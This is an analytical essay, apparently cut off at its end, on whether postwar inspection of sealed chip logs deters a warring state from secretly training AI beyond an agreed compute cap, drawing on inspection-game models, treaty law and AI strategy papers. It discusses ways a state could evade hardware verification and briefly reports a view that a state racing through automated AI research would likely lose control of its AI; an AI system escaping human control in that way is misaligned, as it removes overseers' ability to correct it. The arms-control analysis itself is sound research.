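# Does the prospect of inspection after a war deter secret AI development during it?

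## AI limits that are checked after the war

In arms control, verification means checking whether the other parties to an agreement are keeping to it, through methods such as site inspections, satellite photographs and data exchanges. Researchers have proposed similar checks for agreements on artificial intelligence, mostly for limits on large *training runs*, the computations that produce AI models, which usually take thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. War makes such checks difficult because a government has good reason to keep its enemy's inspectors away from computers it is using to fight. Governments could instead keep sealed records during the war and open them afterwards. A government tempted to cheat would then expect its rival to find out eventually, and the hope is that this would deter it.

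Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree to cap the computation either may use in a single AI training run. Each declares its AI chips and lets the other's inspectors visit its data centres. Then A and B go to war with each other, and the inspectors go home. The chips keep logging traces of what they compute, as the agreement requires, and the logs stay sealed in the country that owns the chips. The inspectors are to return and open the logs when the war ends. Eight months into the war, B is losing ground. Its generals ask for a model that would take far more computation to train than the cap allows, so that they can use it to plan operations and find security flaws in A's networks. B's government has to decide whether to break the agreement.

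There seems to be no study of whether the prospect of inspection after a war deters secret AI development during it. The evidence has to come from related work on the theory of inspections, inspections after past wars, deterrence, how leaders behave, and the debate over whether AI could give one state a strategic advantage.

The generals want *covert development*, which means training or improving AI systems beyond the agreed limits while trying to appear compliant. A *later inspection* (called retrospective verification in the technical literature) is a check, after a war, on whether a state kept to agreed AI limits during it. *Deterrence* is used narrowly here to mean that B refrains from cheating because it expects cheating to do it more harm than good. If B refrains because its chips are busy with other work, the later inspection has not deterred it.

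A later inspection could serve three aims, which are not equally easy to achieve. The first is to find a violation that has already happened, which only requires the records to survive until someone reads them. The second is to prevent the violation, which is harder because it depends on what B's government believes in month eight, before anyone has inspected anything. The third is to reassure A, so that A doesn't break the cap itself out of fear that B already has. Sealed logs give A no information during the war, so A can only infer that B is probably deterred. If A stops believing that, it has a motive to cheat too, however good the logs are.

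### How an inspector could check past training

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early and detailed design for this. (Chinchilla was a language model from 2022.) A trained model consists of numbers called *weights*, so whoever copies them has the model. During training, the weights are split across many chips, and each chip keeps updating its piece. In Shavit's design, the firmware on each chip briefly pauses the chip at random moments and copies its piece of the weights into the owner's storage. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in innocent weights just beforehand. The firmware also computes a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice only that exact piece of data could produce. The chip can send the fingerprint to an outside server or keep it in memory that only the firmware can write to. A wartime data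 centre, cut off from outside networks, would need to keep it on the chip.

An inspector can learn almost nothing from a fingerprint alone, so the owner must also store a *training transcript* for every model, which contains the data, the settings and the intermediate weights. Training is close to deterministic, so the right transcript leads to the logged weights and a false one should not. The owner has to produce a matching transcript for each fingerprint, and the two sides test it without repeating the whole run, which would take as much computation as the original. Whether an owner could forge a transcript that passes was an open problem in 2023, as Shavit noted.

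Inspectors don't have to open every chip, only enough of them to hit at least one that took part in the forbidden run. If they draw a single random sample for the whole period, Shavit's formula for the sample size $s$ becomes

$$s \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log\left(1-\frac{H}{aTC}\left(1-e^{-fT}\right)\right)}$$

where $p$ is the chance of catching the run, $H$ the limit in operations, $a$ the operations one chip performs per day, $T$ the length of the run in days, $C$ the number of chips the state owns and $f$ the number of snapshots per chip per day. The fraction $H/aT$ is the number of chips that the run has to occupy. The last bracket is the chance that a given one of those chips logged at least one snapshot.

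Suppose the limit is about $10^{25}$ operations, roughly seventeen times what Chinchilla took, and B owns 100,000 of the Nvidia H100 chips that Shavit used as a yardstick, each logging a snapshot every ten days on average. If B finishes its run in a month, the run occupies about 3,800 chips, and inspectors who sample about 63 of B's chips have a 90% chance of catching it. If B spreads the work over a year, it needs only 314 chips at a time, and the sample grows to about 730. Over three years, the sample would be about 2,200. (These figures cover runs that reach at least twice the limit, since a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit doesn't show a violation.) Shavit estimated that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so even the three-year case is manageable. Chip fleets and training runs have both grown since 2023, but the delay before inspection does not make the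 required sample too large to check.

A war may well invalidate the assumptions behind the arithmetic. Shavit's inspectors look back over "the past few months", and they know which chips the state owns. A war breaks what arms inspectors call *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record of where controlled items are and how their owners have used them. Some of B's data centres will have been destroyed, and B will have moved chips, stripped some for parts and perhaps smuggled in new ones. Shavit's scheme treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as a financial audit does. But B isn't refusing if it says that the other side's missiles destroyed the missing racks, and for some of the racks this will be true. B will also have had years of unsupervised access to the hardware. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, and relies on the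 damage being visible when someone examines the chip.

Shavit also makes an assumption that matters even more for deterrence, which is that the state under inspection is a "covert adversary". The term comes from cryptography and means a party that may gain from breaking the rules but will only try if it can still appear compliant. This is a reasonable assumption about a government in peacetime, which has trade and alliances to lose, but making it about B in month eight comes close to assuming that deterrence works, which is the point in dispute. If B would accept being exposed in three years to avoid losing this year, it isn't a covert adversary in Shavit's sense, and good detection alone won't stop it.

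### What exists at the end of 2026

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough alone: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and espionage. They expect that states could circumvent the hardware layers until research makes substantial progress, and many of the devices don't exist yet. The layers that rely on people are the closest to ready. This helps a postwar inspection a little, because the engineers who trained B's model will remember doing it. But they would have to survive the war and be willing to talk about work their own side may regard as patriotic.

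Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also conclude that most approaches need years of research first. They are still hopeful, because inspectors with physical access can often make up for missing technology, for example by counting chips and putting up cameras. In the case of A and B, the war prevents that access, so a scheme that has to run unattended depends most on the least mature tools. One of the quicker options they discuss is a tamper-resistant processor that sits beside an existing chip and can save snapshots of that chip's memory. They think one version could be designed and tested in under two years.

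No agreement in force between states caps training runs or provides for opening records after a war. The nearest thing is a dialogue between China and the United States on the risks and benefits of AI. The two countries agreed to hold it, and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The bulletin mentions neither limits nor inspections. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. An incident channel could matter in a crisis, but it gives neither government a way to check what the other is training.

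### Why a state might accept a delayed check

One plausible reason B would refuse inspectors now but promise to let them in later is that inspectors see more than violations. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that monitoring must reveal enough that cheating would probably come to light, but little enough that the monitoring side can't use what it learns to attack the other or outbuild it. In the paper's mathematical model, these conditions set a minimum and a maximum level of openness. When the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible, even though both sides would save money by having one.

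The secrets that lead states to resist inspection can be ordinary. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and it didn't want France to learn how little a British guarantee was worth. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then decided it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own plants. The two sides agreed on a treaty after they narrowed inspectors' access. At one Soviet factory, for example, a sensor was to show only whether a departing missile was of the banned type.

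Delaying inspection until after the war seems to be another way to make openness less risky. The location of a data centre, ammunition forecasts, and knowledge of which model steers which drone are all much less useful to an enemy once the war is over. But this is an inference from the theory. Coe and Vaynman name three things that should ease the trade-off (a trusted third party, better sensing from a distance, and more open societies), and delay isn't among them.

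There are two reasons to be careful with this inference. First, some secrets stay valuable, so a good training method or a flaw in a chip's security may still be worth stealing years later. Second, hostility can outlast the fighting, as it did in Iraq, one of Coe and Vaynman's own cases. Inspections there came after the Gulf War of 1991, but Saddam Hussein obstructed them because the United States was still trying to overthrow him, and the offices that inspectors most wanted to enter were those responsible for his personal security. By Coe and Vaynman's account, he had little weaponry left to hide. Delaying inspections makes B willing to accept them only if B expects A to be less dangerous by the time they begin.

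In the model, monitoring works best when A notices the cheating before the new weapon is ready and can respond in time. An inspection after the war gives A no such chance, so only the prospect of a later penalty can restrain B.

### Whether the limits still bind in wartime

An inspection after the war can find a violation only if the rule still applied during the war. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, gives the fullest statement of the law on this in its *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, with commentaries* (2011). The articles are not a treaty, and the United Nations' *Effects of armed conflicts on treaties* listed no treaty based on them as of July 2015.

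Under article 3, war does not automatically end or suspend a treaty, even between the states that are fighting, but the Commission deliberately avoided a general presumption that treaties continue. If the text has no wartime clause and ordinary interpretation doesn't settle the matter, whether a treaty continues depends on the nature of the treaty and the scale of the war. An annex lists twelve kinds of treaty whose subject matter suggests that they survive, including treaties on humanitarian law, boundaries and human rights, but not arms control. The commentary also describes a line of court decisions under which war can end treaties that are "political" or incompatible with hostilities, and a cap on militarily useful AI between the warring states fits that description well.

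A and B could fix much of this when they draft the agreement. Under article 4, a treaty's own provisions on wartime apply, so they could write that the cap and the logging continue through any war, including one between the two of them. Such a clause might withstand a plea of self-defence. Article 14 lets a state that is defending itself suspend a treaty to the extent that the treaty conflicts with its defence, but the commentary makes an exception for provisions designed to apply in armed conflict. Its examples are humanitarian conventions, and it is unclear whether an AI cap would qualify. Article 15 denies an aggressor any benefit from leaving a treaty because of the war it started. Each government will say that the other started the war, and the question will stay open until the UN Security Council decides, which may never happen.

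B could also withdraw from the treaty. Arms control treaties often contain a withdrawal clause, and under article 9 a state that wants to withdraw from or suspend a treaty because of a war must notify the other parties. The notice takes effect when they receive it, though they may object. After a valid withdrawal, a training run above the old cap breaks no rule, so inspectors who open the logs years later might find a huge model that B was entitled to build. If the drafters make logging a separate obligation, it could remain in force after the cap ends, and A would then at least learn what B had built.

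If B withdraws, A finds out at once and can drop its own restraint. That prospect might be enough to keep B in the treaty in peacetime, but in the middle of a war A is already doing most of what it can to hurt B, so the threat is weaker. Governments have also taken steps short of withdrawal. Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, a year after it invaded Ukraine, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. It did so even though the two countries were not at war with each other.

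### What the argument for deterrence needs

For the prospect of a later inspection to hold B back in month eight, all of the following have to be true, or at least B's government has to think them likely enough:

1. The cap still binds B during the war, and B has not openly left the agreement.
2. The logs survive, and they cover the chips that B would use.
3. Cheating would not win the war so completely that nobody is left to inspect B or punish it.
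4. Inspectors actually get in when the fighting stops, with enough access to draw a fair sample.
5. Discovery brings a penalty, and one large enough to outweigh what B gained.
6. The people deciding in month eight care about a penalty that may arrive years later, possibly under a different government.

The agreement must also be worth relying on for A, so discovery must come while A can still do something about the system B built. A large enough penalty might still deter B even if discovery would come too late for A, but A would be exposed if deterrence failed.

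## The condition under which a later inspection deters

Some of these conditions can make up for weakness in others. If B's generals think that inspectors would probably miss the training run, a harsh enough penalty could still deter them from cheating. A harsher penalty could also offset some chance that the inspectors never get in. To work out how much harsher it has to be, one can treat B's decision as an *inspection game*, a mathematical model in which one party checks whether another is keeping to a rule and the other decides whether to break it. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned some of the first serious work on these games in the early 1960s. Many later games deal with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons.

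### Cheating as a bet

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) starts with ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. If the fare is 3 euros and the fine is 60, a passenger who thinks only about money will buy a ticket when the chance of meeting an inspector is above 5%, because the expected fine is then larger than the fare.

The arms control version has the same structure. A state that complies gets a payoff of zero. If it cheats and the inspectors miss it, it gains $d$. If they find it, it loses $b$. Let $\beta$ be the chance that they miss it. On average, cheating then brings $\beta d - (1-\beta)b$, and the state does better by complying when this is negative, which is the same as

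$$\beta < \frac{1}{1 + d/b}$$

Only the ratio of $d$ to $b$ matters, so nobody has to assign an absolute value to an AI model or a broken alliance, as long as they can compare the two. If B would gain as much from cheating as it would lose from being discovered ($d/b = 1$), $\beta$ has to be below 0.5, so inspectors need to find cheating only slightly more often than they miss it. If the gain is nine times the loss, $\beta$ has to be below 0.1.

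By Shavit's figures, this condition looks easy to meet with a small sample of chips, even when the violation is very tempting. A sample of about 63 chips gave a 90% chance of catching a month-long run, which is exactly the threshold when $d/b = 9$. Doubling the sample would raise the chance to 99%, and the inequality would then hold for gains up to 99 times the loss.

Arms control officials have often objected that models like this one assume that a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that the assumption is unavoidable, because showing that compliance is a state's best choice requires working out what the state would get by cheating.

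### When the cheat keeps its gains

The basic model assumes that discovery wipes out the gain. A state that the inspectors catch ends up with $-b$, whatever it did with the forbidden weapon beforehand. This describes B poorly, though it might be about right for a hidden stock of uranium that inspectors find and remove before anyone has built a bomb. If a new AI model helps B's army hold a front for a year, B keeps the benefit of that year even if inspectors discover this after the ceasefire.

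The same paper contains a model that fits the war better. It covers a fixed period, which ends with a thorough inspection that is certain to find any earlier violation. The cheat's gain grows steadily until someone discovers the violation. If $\Delta t$ is the time from the start of the cheating to its discovery, as a fraction of the whole period, the cheat's payoff is

$$d\,\Delta t - b$$

The letters now mean something slightly different. Here $d$ is what the state would gain by cheating for the entire period, and $b$ is the cost of discovery taken by itself, before anyone counts the gains. (In the basic model, $b$ was the net loss.)

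If nobody inspects before the end, the state can cheat from the first day and collect $d - b$. The final inspection therefore deters only if $b > d$. In the basic model, an inspection that is certain to detect cheating deters with any penalty, however small. Here detection is just as certain, but the penalty must exceed everything the state gained by cheating throughout the war. Better logs can't change this, because the model already assumes that the final inspection never fails.

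The requirement gets easier to meet as the war goes on. If a 24-month war has 16 months left, the most B can still gain by cheating is two thirds of $d$, so a penalty just over that would deter it. With two months left, a penalty just over one twelfth of $d$ would be enough. But B doesn't know when the war will end. If it expects a penalty equal to the gain from twelve months of cheating, it will hold back when it expects peace in six months and cheat when it expects two more years of fighting. The prospect of a later inspection therefore deters B least when B expects a long war, which is also when a violation would harm A most.

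The sealed logs make one large difference by letting inspectors find a violation after it has ended. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2016) studies an inspector who can find a violation only by inspecting while it is happening. The inspectee may cheat several times, and keeps the reward for each success even if it is caught in a later violation. Once the inspector has used up the allotted visits, nothing restrains the inspectee for the rest of the game. Without logs, B would be in the same position during the war from the day the inspectors left. With logs, inspectors can still find a violation from month eight in month thirty, so B has at least some penalty to weigh against its gains.

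### One inspection before the war ends

An *interim inspection* is a check made before the war ends. It might be a single visit by experts from a neutral state, who would read a sample of the logs and report only whether B had exceeded the cap. Avenhaus worked out how much one visit like this helps when the inspected party can see it happen.

Suppose the visit takes place at time $t$, with the whole war counted as 1, and finds any earlier cheating with probability $1 - \beta$. The final inspection still catches whatever the visit misses. If B is going to cheat, it has two sensible times to start:

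- It can start on the first day. The visit then ends the cheating at $t$ with probability $1-\beta$, and otherwise the cheating lasts until the end of the war. On average it lasts $(1-\beta)t + \beta$.
- It can wait until the visitors leave and start then. The cheating lasts $1 - t$.

An early visit leaves B a long stretch afterwards, and a late one leaves it a long stretch before. The best time for the visit makes the two durations equal, which happens at $t = (1-\beta)/(2-\beta)$. Whichever start B chooses, its cheating then lasts $1/(2-\beta)$ of the war on average, so the inspections deter if

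$$\frac{b}{d} > \frac{1}{2-\beta}$$

If the visit catches every violation, it should come exactly halfway through, and the required penalty falls from $d$ to $d/2$. If it misses 10% of violations, the required penalty is about $0.53d$. Even a visit that misses half of them lowers the required penalty to $2d/3$.

*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020), a monograph that collects models of this kind, shows that more visits lower the threshold further. With $k$ perfect visits, the threshold is $1/(k+1)$. It also falls if B can't tell when a visit has taken place, because B then can't wait for the visitors to leave.

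| Inspections before the war ends | Penalty needed, as a multiple of $d$ |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One that B can see, missing 50% of violations | 0.67 |
| One that B can see, missing 10% | 0.53 |
| One that B can see, missing none | 0.50 |
| One at a secret time, missing none | 0.37 |
| Two that B can see, missing none | 0.33 |
| Five that B can see, missing none | 0.17 |

(Every row assumes a perfect inspection at the end and no false alarms.)

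A single secret check is worth almost as much as two visible ones. A visit to a data centre would be hard to hide from the people who run it, but it might be possible to hide a remote check of records. Errors reduce the benefit somewhat. *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) analyses one secret inspection, with river pollution as its example. If the inspection never errs, a polluter that plays its best strategy goes undiscovered for about 37% of the period on average. If the inspector misses 10% of violations and raises a false alarm 10% of the time, the paper's formula gives about 41%. Part of this increase arises because a false alarm lets the polluter learn that the only interim inspection is over.

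Without false alarms, the best time for a visit depends only on $\beta$, so A doesn't need to know how much B values victory or fears sanctions. The bigger obstacle is that A needs to know how long the war will last. A and B could avoid this problem by agreeing on visits at regular intervals. If the visits are perfect and come every six months, B can't cheat for more than six months without being discovered, so a penalty that outweighs the gain from six months of cheating is enough to deter B however long the war lasts.

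All of this assumes that B stops gaining from its secret AI development once A discovers it. In peacetime that would often be true, because inspectors could seal the hardware or other states could cut off the supply of chips. In the middle of a war, A can't make B delete the weights. A could train a similar model itself, which would reduce B's advantage after some months. If A is slow to respond, an interim inspection therefore helps less than the table suggests, though it still helps more than finding out after the war.

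### Discovery in time to matter

The steady gain in this model is also a simplification. A forbidden training run brings B nothing until it finishes, and then perhaps a great deal. Deterrence then depends on whether inspectors find the run before B can use the result.

*Timely inspection and deterrence* (Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, 2001) analyses this kind of problem and defines a *critical time*, the longest a violation may go undetected if the agreement is to achieve its purpose. The idea comes from nuclear inspections, where the IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, these estimates range from seven days for metallic plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium. For an AI cap, the critical time might be the time between the start of a forbidden training run and the first use of the finished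 model, which could be a few months.

In their model the whole period consists of $L$ critical times, and the inspector makes $k$ inspections. Inspectors who arrive within the critical time find the violation with probability $1-\beta$, and the state loses $b$. If they arrive later, the state gets the full $d$, as if nobody had ever found out. The inspector's best plan is to make every critical time equally likely to end with an inspection, so the chance of timely discovery is $(1-\beta)k/L$ wherever the state places its violation. Without false alarms, this deters if

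$$\frac{k}{L} > \frac{1}{(1-\beta)(1 + b/d)}$$

In a three-year war with a critical time of three months, $L = 12$. If inspections are perfect and the penalty is three times the gain $d$, more than a quarter of the three-month periods must end with an inspection to deter B. Three inspections would therefore leave B indifferent, and four would deter it. With only one inspection in the three years, the penalty would have to exceed $11d$, and B must have no idea when the inspection is coming.

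B can predict exactly when an inspection after the war will happen. The inspection is timely only for a run that B starts in the last three months, so B can start earlier and collect $d$ for certain. In this model, an inspection held only at the end does not deter B, however large the penalty.

That conclusion is too strong for B, because it assumes that late discovery does the cheat no harm. If A and its allies can still punish B after the war, B faces $d - b$ and the condition is again $b > d$. For A, though, a discovery two years later still comes too late to keep the forbidden AI model out of the war. Interim inspections also have a limit under the formal model. If a run takes three months and most of its military value comes soon afterwards, one visit halfway through a three-year war won't cut B's gain in half. The visits would have to come about as often as B could finish a run.

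### When the cheat may escape inspection

Inspection is certain in both models, but after a war it may not happen, because B might win or secure a settlement that keeps inspectors out. B may also give little weight to a penalty that is years away. The extension below adds these two possibilities to the end-only case. It is an illustration, not a published result, and its numbers are assumptions.

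Let $w$ be the probability that B, if it has cheated, can refuse inspection when the war ends. Let $\delta$ be the weight B's leaders give to a later penalty, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they mind it as much as an immediate one. The final inspection now misses the violation with probability $\beta$.

If B cheats, it gains $d$ during the war and keeps it. It pays the penalty only if inspectors get in, which has probability $1-w$, and then find the violation, which has probability $1-\beta$. B's leaders count the penalty as $\delta b$. The expected penalty is therefore $(1-w)(1-\beta)\delta b$, and B complies only if this exceeds $d$:

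$$b > \frac{d}{(1-w)(1-\beta)\,\delta}$$

When $w = 0$, $\beta = 0$ and $\delta = 1$, this condition reduces to Avenhaus's, that $b$ must exceed $d$. Moving any of the three away from these ideal values raises the penalty needed, and the effects multiply. The table shows the penalty needed when $\delta = 0.8$.

| Chance that the cheat can refuse inspection ($w$) | Inspectors miss 1% | Inspectors miss 10% | Inspectors miss 50% |
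|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $1.6d$ | $1.7d$ | $3.1d$ |
| 0.7 | $4.2d$ | $4.6d$ | $8.3d$ |
| 0.95 | $25d$ | $28d$ | $50d$ |

When inspectors miss 10% of violations, a penalty of $2d$ is enough to deter B if B has a 20% chance of escaping inspection, but far too small if the chance is 70%. If the chance is 95%, the penalty would have to be about 28 times what B gained from cheating throughout the war. It is hard to see how the losing side could impose a penalty that large.

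Improving the technology from a 10% miss rate to 1% makes little difference in any row. At $w = 0.7$ it lowers the penalty needed from $4.6d$ to $4.2d$, while halving $w$ to 0.35 would lower it to about $2.1d$. Once the logs are reasonably good, A gains more from making sure that inspectors get in. But if the war destroys so many logs that inspectors would miss half of all violations, improving the technology enough to catch nearly all of them would nearly halve the penalty needed.

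These figures can't support a forecast, because nobody knows $b$ or $d$ for a real government. Avenhaus and Krieger warn that even in ordinary applications, analysts can estimate such values only very roughly or not at all. The inequality is more useful for showing what B's leaders would have to believe for the prospect of inspection to restrain them.

### How cheating changes the odds

So far $w$ and $d$ have been separate numbers, but the same AI model could raise both. If the model helps B win the war, it also makes B more likely to be able to turn inspectors away afterwards. The relevant $w$ is therefore B's chance of escaping inspection *if it cheats*, which may be much higher than its chance if it complies. Suppose B would have a 20% chance of escaping inspection without the model and a 70% chance with it. To be deterred, B would have to expect a penalty of $4.6d$, but an analyst who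 used the 20% figure would conclude that $1.7d$ was enough.

Raising the chance of victory is also part of the gain. To see the combined effect, assume that B can refuse inspection if it wins and can't if it loses, and that the model is of no use to B except to help it win. Let $V$ be the value to B of winning rather than losing, $w_0$ its chance of winning if it complies and $w_1$ its chance if it cheats. Then $d = (w_1 - w_0)V$, and the condition becomes

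$$b > \frac{(w_1 - w_0)\,V}{(1-w_1)(1-\beta)\,\delta}$$

As $w_1$ rises, the top of the fraction grows and the bottom shrinks, so the penalty needed to deter B rises quickly. Suppose $\beta$ is still 0.1, $\delta$ is still 0.8, and B has a 20% chance of winning if it complies. If cheating would raise that chance only to 25%, a penalty of about 9% of $V$ is enough. If cheating would raise it to 50%, the penalty has to be about 83% of $V$, which is nearly as bad for B as losing the war. At 70% the penalty has to be 2.3 times as bad as losing the war, and at 95% about 21 times.

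A later inspection could thus deter violations that would give B a small edge, but it is least likely to deter the ones A has most reason to fear. If the worst penalty B can imagine is as bad as defeat, B will comply only if cheating would raise its chance of winning from 20% to no more than about 53%. Deterrence also depends heavily on B's own estimate of what a forbidden model could do, so generals who exaggerate its power will be harder to deter, even if the model would have made little difference.

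An interim inspection would reduce this problem, because it can take place before anyone knows who will win. In the simpler case with $w = 0.7$, if a perfect visit halfway through the war ended B's gain, the required penalty would fall from $4.6d$ to about $2.3d$. It might fall further, since using the forbidden model for only half the war is less likely to bring B victory than using it throughout.

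### What the inequality leaves out

False alarms weaken deterrence, because B has less reason to comply if inspectors may accuse it anyway. Avenhaus adds a probability $\alpha$ that they wrongly accuse a complying state, at a cost of $f$ to that state. Compliance then brings $-f\alpha$ instead of the zero in the basic model, so cheating must bring less than $-f\alpha$ to be deterred. The risk of a false accusation could be large after a war, because B may have lost the records that would clear it. Suppose that B has a 20% chance of refusing inspection whether or not it cheats, and that inspectors would wrongly accuse it 40% of the time if it complied. If a false accusation cost B as much as a true one, the penalty needed to deter cheating would rise from $1.7d$ to about $3.1d$. Avenhaus assumes that a false accusation costs less because further investigation clears it up, but investigators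 may be unable to do that if the war has destroyed the evidence.

**Inspectors who can't commit.** The inequality assumes that A will insist on inspecting if it can. But inspecting is costly, and if A believes that B was deterred, it gains little by checking. B can foresee this. Ticket inspection has the same problem. If every passenger bought a ticket, the transport company would save money by not inspecting, and then everyone would stop buying tickets. In Avenhaus's solution, 2% of passengers travel without a ticket if checking a passenger costs the company 1.20 euros and the fine is 60 euros.

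False alarms make this worse, because they give the inspector another reason not to inspect a state that is probably innocent. In Avenhaus's model, full compliance is impossible when false alarms can occur and the inspector is free to decide whether to inspect. It becomes possible again if the inspector announces an inspection plan and the state believes the inspector will carry it out. Von Stengel similarly finds that, when inspections are repeated, an inspectee obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain if the inspector has committed to a random schedule, but sometimes cheats without that commitment.

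A would be tempted to back out of the inspection during the peace talks. It may want its prisoners back, or a quick end to the fighting, and B may offer these in return for leaving the logs sealed. If B's government expects such a bargain in month eight, that expectation has the same effect as a higher $w$, even if B has no hope of winning. The two states could reduce the danger by giving the inspection to an outside body and making it start automatically at the ceasefire, so that A would have to act to stop it.

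**Divided governments.** In inspection games, the inspected state is a single player that receives the gain and suffers the penalty. In B, the generals would get the model they want, while the penalty for discovery might fall on exporters or on a later government. A general who expects to be dismissed if the front collapses may think $d$ is very large and $b$ is close to zero. If the generals can start a run without the cabinet's approval, whether B cheats depends on their estimates. But a minister who expects to be blamed after the war has a reason to watch the data centres closely.

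**A rival under the same cap.** In Avenhaus's model, the inspector has no violations of its own to hide, and a state that complies gets a payoff of zero. Here, A is both the inspector and an enemy that could break the cap itself. If B suspects that A is already training a forbidden model, complying would mean fighting at a disadvantage, and cheating has the added benefit of removing that disadvantage. Suppose B expects the disadvantage to reduce its payoff by $d$. The total benefit of cheating is then $2d$, and the penalty needed to deter it doubles, from $4.6d$ to about $9.3d$ when $w = 0.7$.

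## If secret AI development wins the war

Suppose B's generals are right about the forbidden model, and B wins the war with its help. A is then in no position to send inspectors into B's data centres. Nobody opens the logs, and B never pays the penalty. If B's government expects this in month eight, the prospect of a later inspection gives it no reason to hold back. The objection has four premises:

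1. B can train the model in secret and put it to use before the war ends.
2. The model gives B a *decisive advantage*, a lead large enough to impose terms on all its rivals, including those with nuclear weapons.
3. A state that has won in this way can refuse inspection.
4. B's leaders foresee all this when they decide whether to cheat.

If all four premises are true, the threat fails in the case A has most reason to fear. The second premise is the most doubtful, but B may be able to escape inspection even if it is false.

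### Finishing the model in time

B has enough chips. By Shavit's figures, 10,000 of the 100,000 chips in the earlier example could do ten times the capped amount of computation in just under four months. In a 24-month war, B could start in month eight, finish in month twelve and have a year left to use the result.

The run also has to survive A's attempts to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) list ways a rival might do this: insiders who tamper with the training data, hackers who quietly degrade the run, cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and finally missiles. They expect states to threaten such attacks even in peacetime against any rival that tries to gain dominance through AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

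Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that these threats are credible in peacetime, partly because an attack on a data centre could escalate to nuclear war. A and B are already at war, so some of that restraint has gone. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field), says that attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan. B could hardly protect the site by moving it underground during the war, since Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that underground data centres can take three to five times as long to build as ordinary ones. But A has to know which building to hit, and two nuclear powers might fight over a third country without attacking each other's territory. B therefore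 has a fair chance of finishing the run, but can't count on it.

A finished model also has to be useful to the army. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that states rarely adopt a technology as fast as it advances, because they have to test it and then change their doctrine and bureaucracies. How long this takes probably depends on the use. B's generals want help planning operations and finding flaws in A's networks. That requires software and people who trust it, so they might have something working within weeks. New missiles or satellites would take longer because they require factories. In a two-year war, a training run that starts in month eight could plausibly give B a useful model, but probably not a fleet of weapons that the model designed.

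### The case for a decisive advantage

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of military superiority that AI might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also overturn the nuclear balance, perhaps by locating every submarine and mobile launcher or by building a missile defence that stops any retaliation. Only a strategic monopoly is decisive in the sense used here, but subnuclear dominance would let B win the war if A has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally willing to protect it.

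The paper's main route to a strategic monopoly is what it calls an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. Its example is 10,000 copies of an AI system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if they sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. If B could start this in month eight of a 24-month war, it could make more than 13 years' worth of progress before the war ended. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a state that tried this at full speed would very probably lose control of its AI, but that some governments would accept the risk rather than fall behind.

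*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the current role of AI coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of such a cycle. The step that matters for a decisive advantage is from AI that helps researchers to AI that replaces them. Nobody knows how much this would speed up progress or how soon progress would level off.

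The agreement between A and B may also fail to deter an intelligence recursion, because its cap applies only to single training runs. B could still set 10,000 copies of a permitted model to work on AI research, and many of the experiments they propose could be small enough to be legal. B might get much of the benefit without breaking the cap, leaving inspectors no violation to find. To deter this, the agreement would also have to limit automated research, and the chips would have to log it.

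### How far ahead B could get

A model that would overwhelm today's armed forces might not overwhelm an enemy whose own AI is only slightly worse. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this with numbered levels of capability. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.) A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but might not dominate one at level 29. To gain a decisive advantage, B therefore needs a large lead that lasts long enough to use.

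The gap between the leading developers is small. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, while Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by more than 14. Models whose weights anyone can download have recently been closer, with an average lag of four months since January 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the lag on 3 December 2026 at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. Kimi had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an independent index in October, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

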